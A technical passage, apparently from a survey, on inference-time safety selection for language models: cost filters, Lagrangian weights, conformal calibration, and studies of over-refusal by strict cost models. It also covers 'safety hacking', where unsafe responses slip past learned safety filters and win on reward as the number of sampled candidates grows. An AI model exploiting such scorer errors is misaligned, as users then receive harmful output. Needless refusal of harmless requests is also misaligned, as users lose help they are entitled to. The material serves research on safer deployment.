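The value of λ above which the rule abstains depends on how the reward and cost models score the refusal, not directly on d. If the refusal's reward were −1 instead of 1, λ would have to exceed 1.75 for the rule to abstain. If its cost were −1 instead of −3, λ would have to exceed 2.5.

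The refusal can also win when it shouldn't. Suppose the only other candidate is E from the batch of five, with a reward of 3 and a cost of −1. E is feasible and more helpful than the refusal, so the cost filter returns it. But at λ = 2, the refusal scores 7 and E scores 5, because the refusal has the lower cost. The rectified score avoids this mistake because it gives the refusal a score of 1 at every λ. The refusal then never beats E, and it still beats P, Q and R once λ is above 5.

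### How reward models score refusals

If the decision to abstain depends on a refusal's reward, reward models need to score refusals consistently. Zheng and colleagues tested whether they do by giving five reward models, and GPT-4o as a judge, the same questions with the same five styles of reply.

When a question sounded harmless, stating a malicious motive moved the reward models' highest scores from full or partial answers to flat refusals and refusals with a reason. This is sensible, but an operator rarely knows a user's motive. Among the refusals, people liked general replies best, but reward models often scored them lowest. When a question sounded harmful, two of the models ranked the full answer first whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower. Replacing one reward model with another could therefore change how often the Lagrangian rule abstains, even if λ and the cost model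 stay the same.

Some of this variation is deliberate. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes a judging guide under which the better reply to a dangerous request is a clear, brief refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains on harmless prompts using the average of a general reward model's score and the score of a second model meant to discourage refusals. Each approach suits its own kind of prompt, but a deployed system receives both kinds and has to use one reward model for both.

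Setting the refusal's reward by hand doesn't solve the problem because the reward scale has no fixed zero. A reward of 1 might be high for one question and low for another. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh instead score the refusal for each prompt and subtract its scores from those of the other candidates. This removes the arbitrary zero, but the model must still score the refusal correctly relative to the other responses.

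### Training a reward model to recognise when nothing is good enough

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, build the option of rejecting everything into the reward model's training. Their labellers can choose the better of two responses or reject both. Rho and Lee call the rejection an outside option, a term from economic models of consumer choice, where a shopper may buy nothing. With J responses, the model is:

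probability of choosing response i = exp(Rᵢ) / (1 + exp(R₁) + … + exp(R_J))

The 1 in the denominator represents the outside option, whose reward is fixed at 0. Rᵢ is then the logarithm of the odds that a labeller chooses response i over rejecting everything, and a positive value means the response is acceptable for that prompt. The safe and unsafe labels in *Safe RLHF* similarly fix the zero of the cost scale. Rho and Lee's zero, however, concerns overall quality, so a harmless but useless answer can fall below it.

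They combine this reward with a loop that can stop early:

1. Sample a small batch of candidates and score them.
2. Compare the best candidate so far with a threshold.
3. If it is above the threshold, return it. Otherwise, sample another small batch.
4. If the budget runs out, abstain or return the best candidate anyway.

To save time, Rho and Lee keep the threshold at 0, so the loop stops at the first batch with a response that appears acceptable. To avoid bad responses, they raise the threshold as the number of candidates grows, because the highest of many imperfect scores is more likely to be above 0 by mistake.

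They calibrate the rising threshold on hard prompts, where fewer than 5% of responses appear to be acceptable. To find these, they generate 150 responses to each prompt and apply a statistical test at the 1% level. Let F(t) be the share of responses to hard prompts that score at most t. The threshold t for n candidates solves

F(t)ⁿ = F(0)

The left side is the probability that all n candidates score at most t, and the right side is the probability that one candidate scores at most 0. For a hard prompt, a large batch is therefore no more likely to pass than a single response is at a threshold of 0. In the experiment, the threshold was 0.260 for 4 candidates, 0.599 for 16 and 0.748 for 32.

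The experiment was small and didn't involve harm. A 270-million-parameter model continued the openings of film reviews, and a continuation counted as acceptable if a sentiment classifier rated it as positive. The same classifier, with random noise added, replaced human labellers. With ordinary best-of-n, the number of unacceptable responses that the reward model scored above 0 rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32. The table compares best-of-32 with two loops of 16. "Withheld" means that the best score did not exceed the threshold.

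| Outcome | Best-of-32, threshold 0 | Two loops of 16, rising threshold | Two loops of 16, threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, shown | 1,539 | 1,053 | 1,510 |
| Unacceptable, shown | 210 | 63 | 225 |
| Acceptable, withheld | 74 | 548 | 73 |
| Unacceptable, withheld | 177 | 336 | 192 |

Rho and Lee report 1,000 test prompts, although each column adds up to 2,000. With the threshold at 0, the loop reduced the average time per prompt from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds and made about as many errors as best-of-32.

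The paper reports that the rising threshold reduced failures by 70%, from 210 to 63. But the threshold also withheld 884 responses, or 44% of the total, compared with 251, or 13%, for best-of-32. Of the 884 withheld responses, 548 were acceptable. Among the responses shown, the share of unacceptable ones fell by about half, from 12.0% to 5.6%, and the rest of the 70% reduction came from answering less often.

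The loop would also work with a cost filter. At q = 0.3, sampling five candidates at a time and stopping at the first batch with a feasible one takes about 6 generations on average instead of 20. The chance of finding no feasible candidate in twenty stays at 0.08%. However, the reward model would usually have only one or two feasible candidates to choose from, so the answers would be less helpful.

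### Counting the prompts that get no answer

A system that refuses every request has a perfect safety rate, and some published results show milder versions of this. In *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji and colleagues found that ARGS, a method that steers each token by reward, could give safe answers, but with very poor rewards because most of them were very short. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh applied several selection rules to 440 unsafe requests, using GPT-OSS-20B to score the candidates. Two simple rules selected harmful answers less than 1% of the time, compared with 22% for their own method, but they mostly picked blunt, low-quality refusals.

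Leaving abstentions out of the calculation can also hide a change in risk. Wachi and colleagues report the percentage of returned responses that are unsafe. With ShieldGemma as the filter, this rate rose from 12.1% with one candidate to 14.8% with 256, while abstentions fell from 14.2% to 1.3%. Multiplying each rate by the share of prompts answered gives unsafe responses to roughly 10% of all prompts with one candidate and 15% with 256. Users would see about 40% more unsafe responses, although the reported rate rose by only about 22%.

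Users can use the share of returned responses that are unsafe to judge how far to trust an answer, while the operator can use the share of all prompts that receive an unsafe response to judge how much harm the system may cause. Converting one rate into the other requires the abstention rate.

Abstention rates are also hard to interpret unless they are reported separately for harmful and harmless prompts. Wachi and colleagues use only harmful requests, so many of the abstentions may be correct. On harmless prompts, every abstention is a failure, and so is every refusal that the base model writes and the filter lets through. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) sorts replies to harmless prompts into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and counts both kinds of refusal. The same count on a cost filter's final output would include both the fallback responses and any refusals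 selected for having the highest reward.

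## Setting the threshold or the weight for a deployment

The threshold d and the weight λ affect only the selection step, so an operator can change either without retraining the base model or the scoring models. A service can use different values for different products or groups of users, such as a lower d in an app for children. If separate cost models score different kinds of harm, each kind can have its own threshold or weight. The filter keeps only candidates that meet every threshold, and the Lagrangian score subtracts a separately weighted cost for each kind.

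An operator can test a new threshold d or weight λ on stored candidates. Suppose a log holds 2,000 prompts with 20 candidates each, along with every candidate's reward and cost. The operator can repeat the selection with the new setting without generating or scoring any more responses. The results show how the average reward, the average cost and the share of infeasible batches would change, and staff can read the responses that differ. The log has to include the rewards of infeasible candidates, because a looser threshold could make them feasible.

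The log also needs borderline cases, because without them you can't tell which threshold is better. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions where every candidate carried little risk, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh found that their method performed about the same as a cost filter and ordinary best-of-n. On unsafe requests, their method's advantage over the filter came from responses with a predicted probability of being unsafe between 0.1 and 0.5.

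### Calibrating λ from a cost budget

An operator who uses the Lagrangian score has to turn an average budget τ into a weight. Chittepu and colleagues call their method for doing this LARA, short for Lagrangian Reward Augmentation. It estimates the dual function on sampled responses, and in their experiments it worked as follows:

1. Take 2,000 prompts from the training part of BeaverTails, a public dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm.
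2. Sample 20 responses to each prompt from the base model, and score the reward and cost of each.
3. For any λ, compute the empirical dual, which is the average over prompts of β · log( average of exp((r − λc)/β) over the 20 responses ), plus λτ.
4. Find the λ that minimises it by binary search.
5. Repeat the search on 10,000 bootstrap resamples of the data, and use the 97.5th percentile of the results.

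Binary search works because the slope of the empirical dual never falls as λ rises. If the slope is negative at the midpoint of the search interval, the minimum is in the upper half, and otherwise it is in the lower half. Twenty halvings narrow the interval [0, 20] to a width of about 0.00002. Every step reuses the stored scores, so all 10,000 resamples took about two minutes.

A standard bootstrap resample draws 2,000 prompts from the original 2,000 with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. The spread of λ across resamples shows how much the estimate depends on which prompts were sampled, and using the 97.5th percentile guards against a λ that is too low by chance. Chittepu and colleagues also intend this margin to cover differences between calibration and deployment prompts, although they call it a heuristic and don't analyse it theoretically. Resampling can't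 produce a kind of prompt that the calibration set lacks, so the margin may be far too small for new traffic.

### What the finite-sample theorem requires

Chittepu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the estimate from step 4. Let N be the number of prompts, K the number of responses per prompt, and Λ the upper end of the search interval. The theorem assumes that every reward is between −R and R and every cost between −C and C. It also assumes that the true dual function has a single minimum λ* strictly inside the interval and a second derivative of at least some positive number μ throughout the interval. This second derivative is the variance of the cost under the tilted policy, averaged over prompts and divided by β, so μ is tiny if the tilted policy almost always produces responses of the same cost at some λ in the interval.

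With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is then within ε/μ of λ*, where ε is the sum of two errors:

prompt error = 2C · √( 2 log(2(N + 1)/δ) / N ) + C²Λ/(βN)

response error = (C/√K) · (ρ + ρ²/2), where ρ = exp( 2(R + ΛC)/β )

The result holds only if ε is smaller than μ times the distance from λ* to the nearer end of the interval.

The response error grows exponentially in ρ, so it can be very large even when the parameters are moderate. Suppose R, C, Λ and β are all 1, so ρ is about 55. With 2,000 prompts, 20 responses each and δ = 0.05, the prompt error is about 0.21 and the response error about 345. But ε would have to be below 0.5, because μ can't exceed 1 here and λ* is at most 0.5 from the nearer end of its range. Reducing the response error to 0.1 would take about 240 million responses per prompt. Raising β to 10 reduces the response error to about 0.58, but it also limits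 μ to 0.1, so ε would have to be below 0.05.

The theorem therefore shows that the estimate converges as N and K grow, but it gives no useful error bound for 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, which covers the worst case. The response error also measures the gap between weighting K sampled responses and tilting the base model's whole distribution. A system that chooses from 20 candidates never uses the whole distribution, so part of this gap may not matter.

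### How λ grows as the budget tightens

Chittepu and colleagues calibrated λ for a range of budgets with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, and measured the average cost of best-of-20 at each one:

| Budget τ | Calibrated λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.5 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −4 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.5 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5 | infeasible | – |

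Selecting by reward alone already gives an average cost of −3.503, which meets a budget of −3 without any cost penalty. Raising λ from 0 to 0.605 lowers the average cost by 0.63, but a further increase to 17.373 lowers it by only another 0.39. Near the lowest average cost the base model can reach, the rule already selects a candidate close to the lowest cost in most batches, so further reductions are small and sacrifice a lot of reward. At λ = 17.4, the rule gives up as much as 1.7 units of reward to lower cost by 0.1 units.

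No weight meets a budget of −5. At that budget, the slope of the empirical dual is negative at every λ, so the binary search ends at the upper limit of its interval and returns a number that looks like a valid weight. An operator can check for this by averaging the lowest cost in each calibration batch over prompts. Best-of-n can't get below that average on those batches, so a tighter budget requires larger batches, a low-cost refusal in every batch, or a different base model.

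The budgets in the main experiments also depended on the model. Chittepu and colleagues used τ = −4 for Llama-3.2-3B, which already had a low average cost, and τ = 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B. These values reflect what each model could reach, so an operator can't use them as a general standard of acceptable harm.

### Keeping the batch size the same

A λ calibrated with 20 responses per prompt may be too low for a system that samples fewer. Chittepu and colleagues warn against reusing it this way because selecting from a smaller batch can't shift the output as far from the base model's usual responses as the calibration assumed. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, A has a cost of 2 and D has a cost of −4. At λ = 1, the rule returns D whenever the batch contains it. The average cost is almost exactly −4 with 20 candidates but −2.5 with two, which would exceed a budget of −3.

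Despite the advice to use at least as many candidates as in calibration, a larger batch can also break the budget. At λ = 0.5, A scores highest, so the average cost rises from 0.5 with two candidates to almost 2 with twenty. Extra candidates raise or lower the average cost depending on which outputs score highest. The safest choice is to calibrate with the same n and sampling settings as the deployed system.

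### How the calibrated weight performed

To test the calibration, Chittepu and colleagues measured the cost of best-of-20 on BeaverTails test prompts at weights above and below the calibrated one. The cost exceeded the budget at lower weights. Higher weights kept it within the budget but gave up more reward than necessary. The same happened with Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

They then compared best-of-20 with other methods on 1,024 of the test prompts. For Llama-3.2-3B, the calibrated weight was about 0.6, and they also tried weights of 0 and 2. Two baselines were models trained with *Safe RLHF* and with SafeDPO, respectively; SafeDPO learns from preference pairs without reinforcement learning. Three more baselines, ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q, steer the base model token by token. Separate reward and cost models with seven billion parameters scored the results.

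*Safe RLHF* gave the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Best-of-20 at the calibrated weight was the best of the methods that leave the base model unchanged. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. Raising λ to 2 reduced helpfulness for little gain in harmlessness. The token-level methods were less helpful than the base model itself. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this partly to scoring unfinished text with models trained on complete responses.

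Training therefore still has an advantage when an operator has the compute for it and the limit on harm is stable. *Safe RLHF* used four A100 GPUs for training, but the trained model generates one response per prompt, while best-of-20 generates twenty. LARA's advantage is that it can be calibrated to a new budget in minutes once responses have been generated and scored.

Chittepu and colleagues recommend relying on the scoring models instead of GPT-4o-mini, because its ratings of best-of-20 barely changed with λ. They argue that the judge merges helpfulness and harmlessness, citing a 0.73 correlation between its two ratings. But that correlation covers all the methods together, and a method that writes poor text could get low ratings on both scales even from a judge that distinguishes them. GPT-4o-mini also rated the token-level methods as more harmless when λ was higher, so its ratings can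 reflect the effect of λ when that effect is large enough. For best-of-20, the calibrated weight lowered the average cost by only 0.63, which may have been too little to change the ratings noticeably.

### Choosing d from labelled responses

The cost filter keeps every measured cost at or below d without calibration, but the operator needs human labels to find out how many of the responses that pass are harmful. One approach is to run the filter at several thresholds on a sample of prompts, label the responses it returns, and use the highest d with an acceptable share of harmful ones. This tends to underestimate the harmful share because a threshold can meet the target on the sample by luck.

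Conformal risk control corrects for this. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for any model with an adjustable setting and a measurable loss. Let α be the highest acceptable share of prompts that receive a harmful response, N the number of labelled prompts, and H(d) the number of those prompts for which the filter returns a harmful response at threshold d. The rule is to use the largest d for which

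(H(d) + 1) / (N + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the response to the next, unlabelled prompt as harmful. *CORA* (2026) applies the same formula to AI agents that operate phone apps, where a user might allow at most 1% of automatic actions to be harmful. With 1,000 labelled prompts and a 1% target, H(d) can be at most 9. With fewer than 99 prompts, no threshold qualifies even if none of the responses are harmful, so the system must always use its fallback. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999 prompts.

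The proof requires that loosening the setting never reduce the loss on any prompt. *CORA* meets this condition because it decides only whether to allow one proposed action, but a filter that chooses among candidates may violate it. In the batch of five, the filter returns C at d = 0 and A at d = 2. If the cost model is wrong about both, and C is harmful while A is harmless, loosening the threshold turns a harmful outcome into a harmless one. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without the condition, the true loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum whatever the target.

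One remedy is to count the worst outcome at the current setting or any stricter one. For the cost filter, a prompt then counts towards H(d) if the filter would return a harmful response at threshold d or any lower threshold. Only undominated candidates need labels, since the filter never returns the others. When reward and cost are unrelated, a batch of twenty has about 3.6 undominated candidates on average, so 1,000 prompts need about 3,600 labels instead of 20,000.

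In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) label every candidate and use the worst human rating among those that pass. This takes more labels and gives a stricter threshold, but the result holds however the system chooses among feasible candidates, so an operator could replace the reward model without recalibrating d. The method can limit the average of the worst ratings as well as the overall average.

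In a test on 10,000 prompts with responses from LLaMA 2 7B, the method kept harm within its targets even when the machine's scores had a correlation of only 0.57 with the "human" ratings, which actually came from a toxicity classifier called Detoxify. When the scores and ratings agreed more closely, it took fewer samples to find a response that passed.

There are also less strict ways to handle a loss that can fall. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a version that corrects the average loss curve instead of each prompt's loss, but its guarantee holds only as the sample becomes very large. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the theory to choosing several settings at once, which could suit a filter with a separate threshold for each kind of harm.

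### What the guarantee covers

The limit α applies on average over possible calibration samples as well as over new prompts, so an unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that is too loose. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare this with a stronger guarantee that keeps the true rate within the target for at least, say, 95% of calibration samples. They suggest the stronger guarantee when a single violation would be serious and there are enough labelled examples. With 1,000 calibration prompts and a 1% target, an exact binomial bound at the 95% level allows at most 4 harmful responses, while the average guarantee allows 9.

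A fallback counts as harmless in this calculation, so α limits the share of all prompts that get a harmful response, not the harmful share of the responses that pass the filter.

The guarantee holds even with a poor cost model, but the system then has to use its fallback more often to meet the target. Schirmer and colleagues found a similar drawback when they calibrated thresholds to limit false alarms. With scores from Llama Guard, their monitors caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations in a red-teaming dataset. On another dataset, a classifier trained for that task caught nearly all the harmful cases.

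A deployment can also meet an overall limit while one group has a high rate of harm. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a paper on checking the tool calls of AI agents, sets a separate threshold and risk limit for each type of data field and pools the types that it can't certify individually. Doing the same for ten user groups with a 1% limit each would take at least 99 labelled prompts per group. If several kinds of harm have different limits but share one threshold, Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate the threshold that each limit requires and use the strictest.

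Conformal risk control can also set λ, using the measured cost of the selected response as the loss. Raising λ never raises that cost in any batch, so the method needs no correction for a loss that moves the wrong way. If no cost can exceed B, the operator uses the smallest λ for which

(sum of the selected costs on the N calibration prompts + B) / (N + 1) ≤ τ

With 2,000 prompts, B = 10 and τ = −4, the average cost on the calibration prompts must be at most −4.007. This calibration needs no human labels, because τ refers to the cost model's own scores. It applies directly to best-of-n, so it avoids both the mismatch with the tilted policy and the exponential constants in LARA's theorem. The proof requires every batch to contain a candidate with a cost of at most τ, and the operator can ensure this by adding a low-cost refusal.

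### When the mix of prompts changes

These calibrations all assume that new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. A small change in that distribution can push the average cost over budget. At τ = −4, LARA's weight gave an average cost of −4.131. If 1% of the prompts were replaced by ones whose selected responses have a cost of 10, the average would rise to −3.99, just over the budget.

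The cost filter limits measured cost for any mix of prompts, but the calibrated rate of actual harm can change with the mix. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which calibrates classifiers that screen email, notes that an error rate can grow by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If a new kind of prompt replaces 5% of the traffic, the distance is at most 0.05, so a 1% rate of harm could rise to about 6%.

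Thresholds have had mixed results when moved to new data. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. In 16 transfers to datasets where the model's error rate was above the target, fixed thresholds missed the target 14 times. In *CARE* (2026), a paper on medical summaries, 19 of 20 transfers stayed within a 15% limit, and the other reached 15.5%. The original thresholds had a wide safety margin that absorbed much of the change, but the paper still advises recalibrating for each new domain.

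A change in the data can also make a system too cautious. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a safety classifier that decides a case automatically when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise sends it for review. The threshold was chosen so that the classifier would decide at least 80% of cases automatically, but without training to calibrate its confidence, it decided only 34% to 42% on three unfamiliar benchmarks. The equivalent problem for a cost filter would be a jump in refusals.

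If the operator knows how the mix of prompts has changed, they can update either setting by reweighting the stored prompts. If risky prompts rise from 10% to 30% of traffic, each stored risky prompt counts three times as much as before, and each ordinary one counts 7/9 as much. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a weighted version of their rule keeps its guarantee when the prompt weights are known and the losses for a given prompt haven't changed. They suggest estimating unknown weights with a classifier trained to tell old prompts from new ones. For a new type of attack, the operator needs fresh data because there are no stored examples to reweight.

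Another option is to adjust the setting continuously. Kotte tested a method that updates the threshold after each result. It cut violations from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually, but at every update speed tested it failed on the same 14 of 16 abrupt transfers as the fixed thresholds. Adjusting d this way requires knowing whether each returned response was harmful, which a person usually has to judge. Adjusting λ to meet τ is easier because the system already has the measured cost of every response.

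Operators can watch the pass rate and the average cost of candidates for signs that the prompts have changed. But both can stay steady while harm increases, for example if a new style of request produces harmful responses that the cost model scores as safe. Regularly labelling a fresh sample of returned responses can catch this.

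## Errors in the scoring models, and how more samples amplify them

Both rules rely on learned scores, so a wrong score can make either return a harmful response. But they use the scores differently, so an error that changes one rule's choice may not affect the other's.

### What each rule needs from the scores

Suppose a prompt's topic causes a cost model to add the same amount to every candidate's cost. As shown earlier, this leaves the Lagrangian ranking unchanged but can change the cost filter's choice. In the batch of five at d = 0, adding 1 to every cost makes C infeasible, and the filter returns D. Subtracting 2 from every cost makes A feasible, and the filter returns A. At λ = 1, Lagrangian-scored selection returns D with the original costs and after either shift.

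A shift of this kind can still affect the Lagrangian rule through calibration. If the cost model adds 1 to the costs for a tenth of the prompts, the measured average cost rises by 0.1, and the operator needs a higher λ for every prompt to meet the same budget τ.

The filter is less sensitive to the reward scale. It uses rewards only to rank feasible candidates, so any change that preserves their order leaves its choice unchanged. Replacing each reward in the batch with its square root turns 9, 7, 5, 4 and 3 into about 3, 2.6, 2.2, 2 and 1.7, and the filter still returns C at d = 0. The Lagrangian score at λ = 0.5 switches from A to D. No new λ would restore the old choices in every batch, because the square root reduces different gaps to the same size. The gap of 5 between rewards of 9 and 4 becomes 1, as does the gap of 15 between 64 and 49.

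| Change to the scores | Cost filter | Lagrangian score |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to all costs for one prompt | Choice can change | No change |
| Double all costs | No change if d also doubles | No change if λ halves |
| Double all rewards | No change | No change if λ also doubles |
| Change rewards in another way that keeps their order | No change | Choice can change |

The Lagrangian score relies on the size of reward differences, which raters never report directly. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether a true numerical reward exists at all when people only compare responses. If the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions hold, the difference between two responses' rewards is the log-odds that one is preferred to the other. The filter avoids this problem but needs a cost scale on which d means the same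 thing for every prompt.

### Does pairwise training push safe responses above zero?

Pandit and colleagues argue that the *Safe RLHF* cost model does not provide such a scale. Its training loss combines comparisons with safety labels, and they claim that the comparisons can outweigh the labels and give a safe response a positive cost. A filter at d = 0 would then reject that response.

Their example has two kinds of safe response. The safer kind has a fixed cost of −0.9, and the other has an unknown cost u. Raters always mark the second kind as more harmful, though still safe. With N comparisons and K labels, the part of the loss that depends on u is

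−N · log σ(u + 0.9) − K · log σ(−u)

The first term pushes u up, and the second pushes it down. Five responses make ten pairs, so Pandit and colleagues set N = 10 and K = 5. The minimum is then at about u = 0.1, just on the unsafe side.

But in the loss that Dai and colleagues use, every comparison comes with a safety label for each of its two responses, so ten comparisons involving the second kind of response provide ten labels for it, not five. With K = N, the minimum is at u = −0.45, halfway between zero and the safer response's cost. The same calculation gives a negative u for any negative fixed cost.

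Fixing the safer response's cost at −0.9 also creates a conflict that training could avoid by lowering that cost, which satisfies the comparisons without raising u. Even with N = 10 and K = 5, a safer-response cost of −10 and u = −5 give a loss of about 0.1, compared with 6.9 for −0.9 and 0.1. The example therefore doesn't establish a structural flaw in the *Safe RLHF* loss. However, a real model can't set each score freely, and noisy labels or limited training could still leave safe responses with costs above zero.

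A second example in the same paper gives a loss of 12.2 for a safe response with a cost of −0.916 and an unsafe one with a cost of 2.609, even though the model scored both correctly. The calculation reverses Dai and colleagues' convention by treating the safe response as the one that should have the higher cost. With the right order, the loss is about 0.44.

Pandit and colleagues' measurements are stronger evidence of a problem. They generated responses to 1,000 prompts with the *Safe RLHF* model, scored them with two cost models, and asked experts to check the responses that each cost model rated safe:

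| Cost model | Rated safe | Experts agreed | Experts disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| CS-RLHF | 786 | 714 | 72 |

At least 714 of the responses were safe, so the *Safe RLHF* cost model rejected at least 628 safe ones. A filter with a 9.4% average pass rate would find no feasible candidate in at least 14% of batches of twenty. The stricter model therefore made the system refuse far more often, but the share of unsafe responses among those that passed was about the same for both models, at 8.5% and 9.2%.

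The test prompts came from Pandit and colleagues' own collection, which may favour their cost model because they trained it on similar data. But the difference was even larger on XSTest, a public benchmark of harmless prompts that sound dangerous and harmful prompts that resemble them. On responses from the *Safe RLHF* model, the CS-RLHF cost model scored 0.91 out of 1 and the *Safe RLHF* cost model scored 0.07. These tests measure only whether a cost model puts each response on the correct side of the threshold, so a model that rates nearly everything unsafe could still rank responses well enough for the Lagrangian score.

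How much the error changes the Lagrangian ranking depends on what causes the high costs. Pandit and colleagues attribute them to the cost model's sensitivity to keywords. If the prompt's topic puts the same words in every candidate, the error is close to a constant shift, and the ranking barely changes. But in one of their examples, the *Safe RLHF* cost model rated a refusal unsafe when it called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". If a harmful answer to the same prompt doesn't contain such words, the cost model may give it a lower cost than the refusal, which biases both rules toward the harmful answer.

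### Contamination and amplification

A cost filter can make a system less helpful by rejecting safe responses, or dangerous by accepting unsafe ones. Wachi and colleagues study the second error. They define safety hacking as returning a response that passes the learned safety check but is actually unsafe, so abstaining doesn't count.

Safety hacking begins with contamination, in which the safety model misclassifies some unsafe responses as safe and they enter the feasible set. In the second stage, amplification, the reward model scores those responses higher than the safe ones. Contamination is worst on prompts where few responses pass the safety filter. If 1% of all responses are unsafe but pass, they make up 1.2% of the feasible set when the pass rate is 83%, but 20% when it is 5%.

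Amplification depends on the highest rewards in each group. For one sampled response, let a(t) be the probability that it is safe, feasible and has a reward above t. Let b(t) be the probability that it is unsafe, feasible and has a reward above t. Wachi and colleagues prove that, for any t,

probability of safety hacking ≥ (1 − a(t))ⁿ − (1 − a(t) − b(t))ⁿ

The right-hand side is the probability that no safe feasible candidate scores above t while at least one unsafe feasible candidate does. The filter must then return an unsafe response. A similar argument gives an upper bound for any s:

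probability of safety hacking ≤ 1 − (1 − b(s))ⁿ + (1 − a(s) − b(s))ⁿ

This bound holds because the filter returns a safe response whenever some safe feasible candidate scores above s and no unsafe feasible one does.

Suppose 1% of responses are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe response that passes. If t is the highest reward of any safe response that passes, then a(t) is 0 and b(t) is 0.01, so the lower bound is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.18 for 20 candidates, 0.63 for 100 and 0.99 for 500. The safety model is equally accurate in all three cases, but a larger batch is more likely to contain an unsafe response that it wrongly passes.

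An operator can estimate the risk of safety hacking by counting the safe and unsafe feasible candidates above a high reward level. If a batch has on average at most 0.1 safe ones and at least 3 unsafe ones above that level, the probability of safety hacking is at least 86%. If it has on average at least 3 safe ones and at most 0.1 unsafe ones, the probability is at most 15%.

### When more samples make safety hacking certain

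Wachi and colleagues also give a condition under which the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 as n grows. The condition requires a reward threshold that rises with n, such that the expected number of safe feasible candidates above it approaches zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit. This means the rewards of unsafe responses must have a heavier upper tail than those of safe ones.

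This can happen even when unsafe responses are rare and usually have low rewards. Suppose the reward model's errors have roughly normal upper tails, with a larger standard deviation for unsafe feasible responses than for safe ones. If true rewards are bounded, then as n grows, the largest errors determine which response is selected, and those errors come from the unsafe group. If these conditions hold for 5% of prompts, the overall rate of safety hacking approaches a limit of at least 5%.

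High average accuracy doesn't prevent safety hacking. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with one safe and one unsafe response, where the base model produces the unsafe one with probability ε. Both responses pass the filter, and the reward model prefers the unsafe one. The root-mean-square errors of both scoring models are proportional to √ε, so they approach zero as ε does. But for any fixed ε > 0, the probability of safety hacking is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows.

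With ε = 0.0001, the chance of safety hacking is 0.2% in a batch of twenty candidates and reaches 95% at about 30,000. The limiting result is a reason for caution about scaling up the search, but at ordinary batch sizes the rate of contamination may matter more.

A simulation separates the effect of the tails from the effect of sample size. Of the candidates, 39% are safe and feasible, 1% are unsafe and feasible, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The true reward is 0.8 for safe feasible candidates and 0.2 for unsafe feasible ones. The learned reward is the true reward plus normal noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the safe feasible group and 1.0 for the unsafe feasible group.

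The share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192, while the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among feasible candidates kept the unsafe share close to its starting level. When Wachi and colleagues gave both groups the same noise of 0.2, the filter returned no unsafe responses once n reached 32. More samples can therefore make the filter safer or less safe, depending on the reward model's errors.

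### Safety hacking in a language model

Wachi and colleagues then measured safety hacking on their 714 harmful test prompts, with Llama Guard 3 as the filter. They used a separate classifier from the HarmBench project to identify unsafe responses. With Beaver, the *Safe RLHF* reward model, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 256 raised the unsafe share of returned responses from 9.1% to 13.4%.

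They repeated the test with another reward model, Skywork, keeping the responses, filter decisions and safety labels the same. This time the unsafe share fell from 9.1% to 6.8%.

To explain the difference, they split safety hacking into two cases. Either every feasible candidate in the batch is unsafe, or the batch has feasible candidates of both kinds and an unsafe one has the highest reward:

| Cause of the unsafe response | One candidate | 256, Beaver | 256, Skywork |
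|---|---|---|---|
| No safe candidate was feasible | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe candidate outscored the safe ones | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

Larger batches usually contained at least one safe feasible candidate, which removed most of the original failures. With Beaver, however, ranking by reward created more failures than the extra candidates prevented, and the same happened with ShieldGemma as the filter. When a batch of 256 had both safe and unsafe feasible candidates, an unsafe one ranked first 35% of the time.

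Beaver's training is a likely explanation. Dai and colleagues trained their reward model on helpfulness separately from harm, so it may score a full answer to a harmful request above a refusal. A reward model trained on general preferences may have learned to penalise harmful answers as well. Scoring helpfulness separately therefore removes a second check on harmful answers that the cost model misses.

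The HarmBench classifier makes mistakes, all the prompts were harmful requests, and one base model wrote every response. The results for Skywork also stop at 256 candidates, so they don't rule out a rise in larger batches. Despite these limits, the experiment suggests a practical test. Operators can label the highest-reward feasible candidates on difficult prompts and check whether the unsafe ones tend to rank highest. A threshold calibrated at one batch size also needs rechecking before n changes, because the share of harmful responses can change even when d stays the same.

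### Reward errors and cost errors under the Lagrangian score

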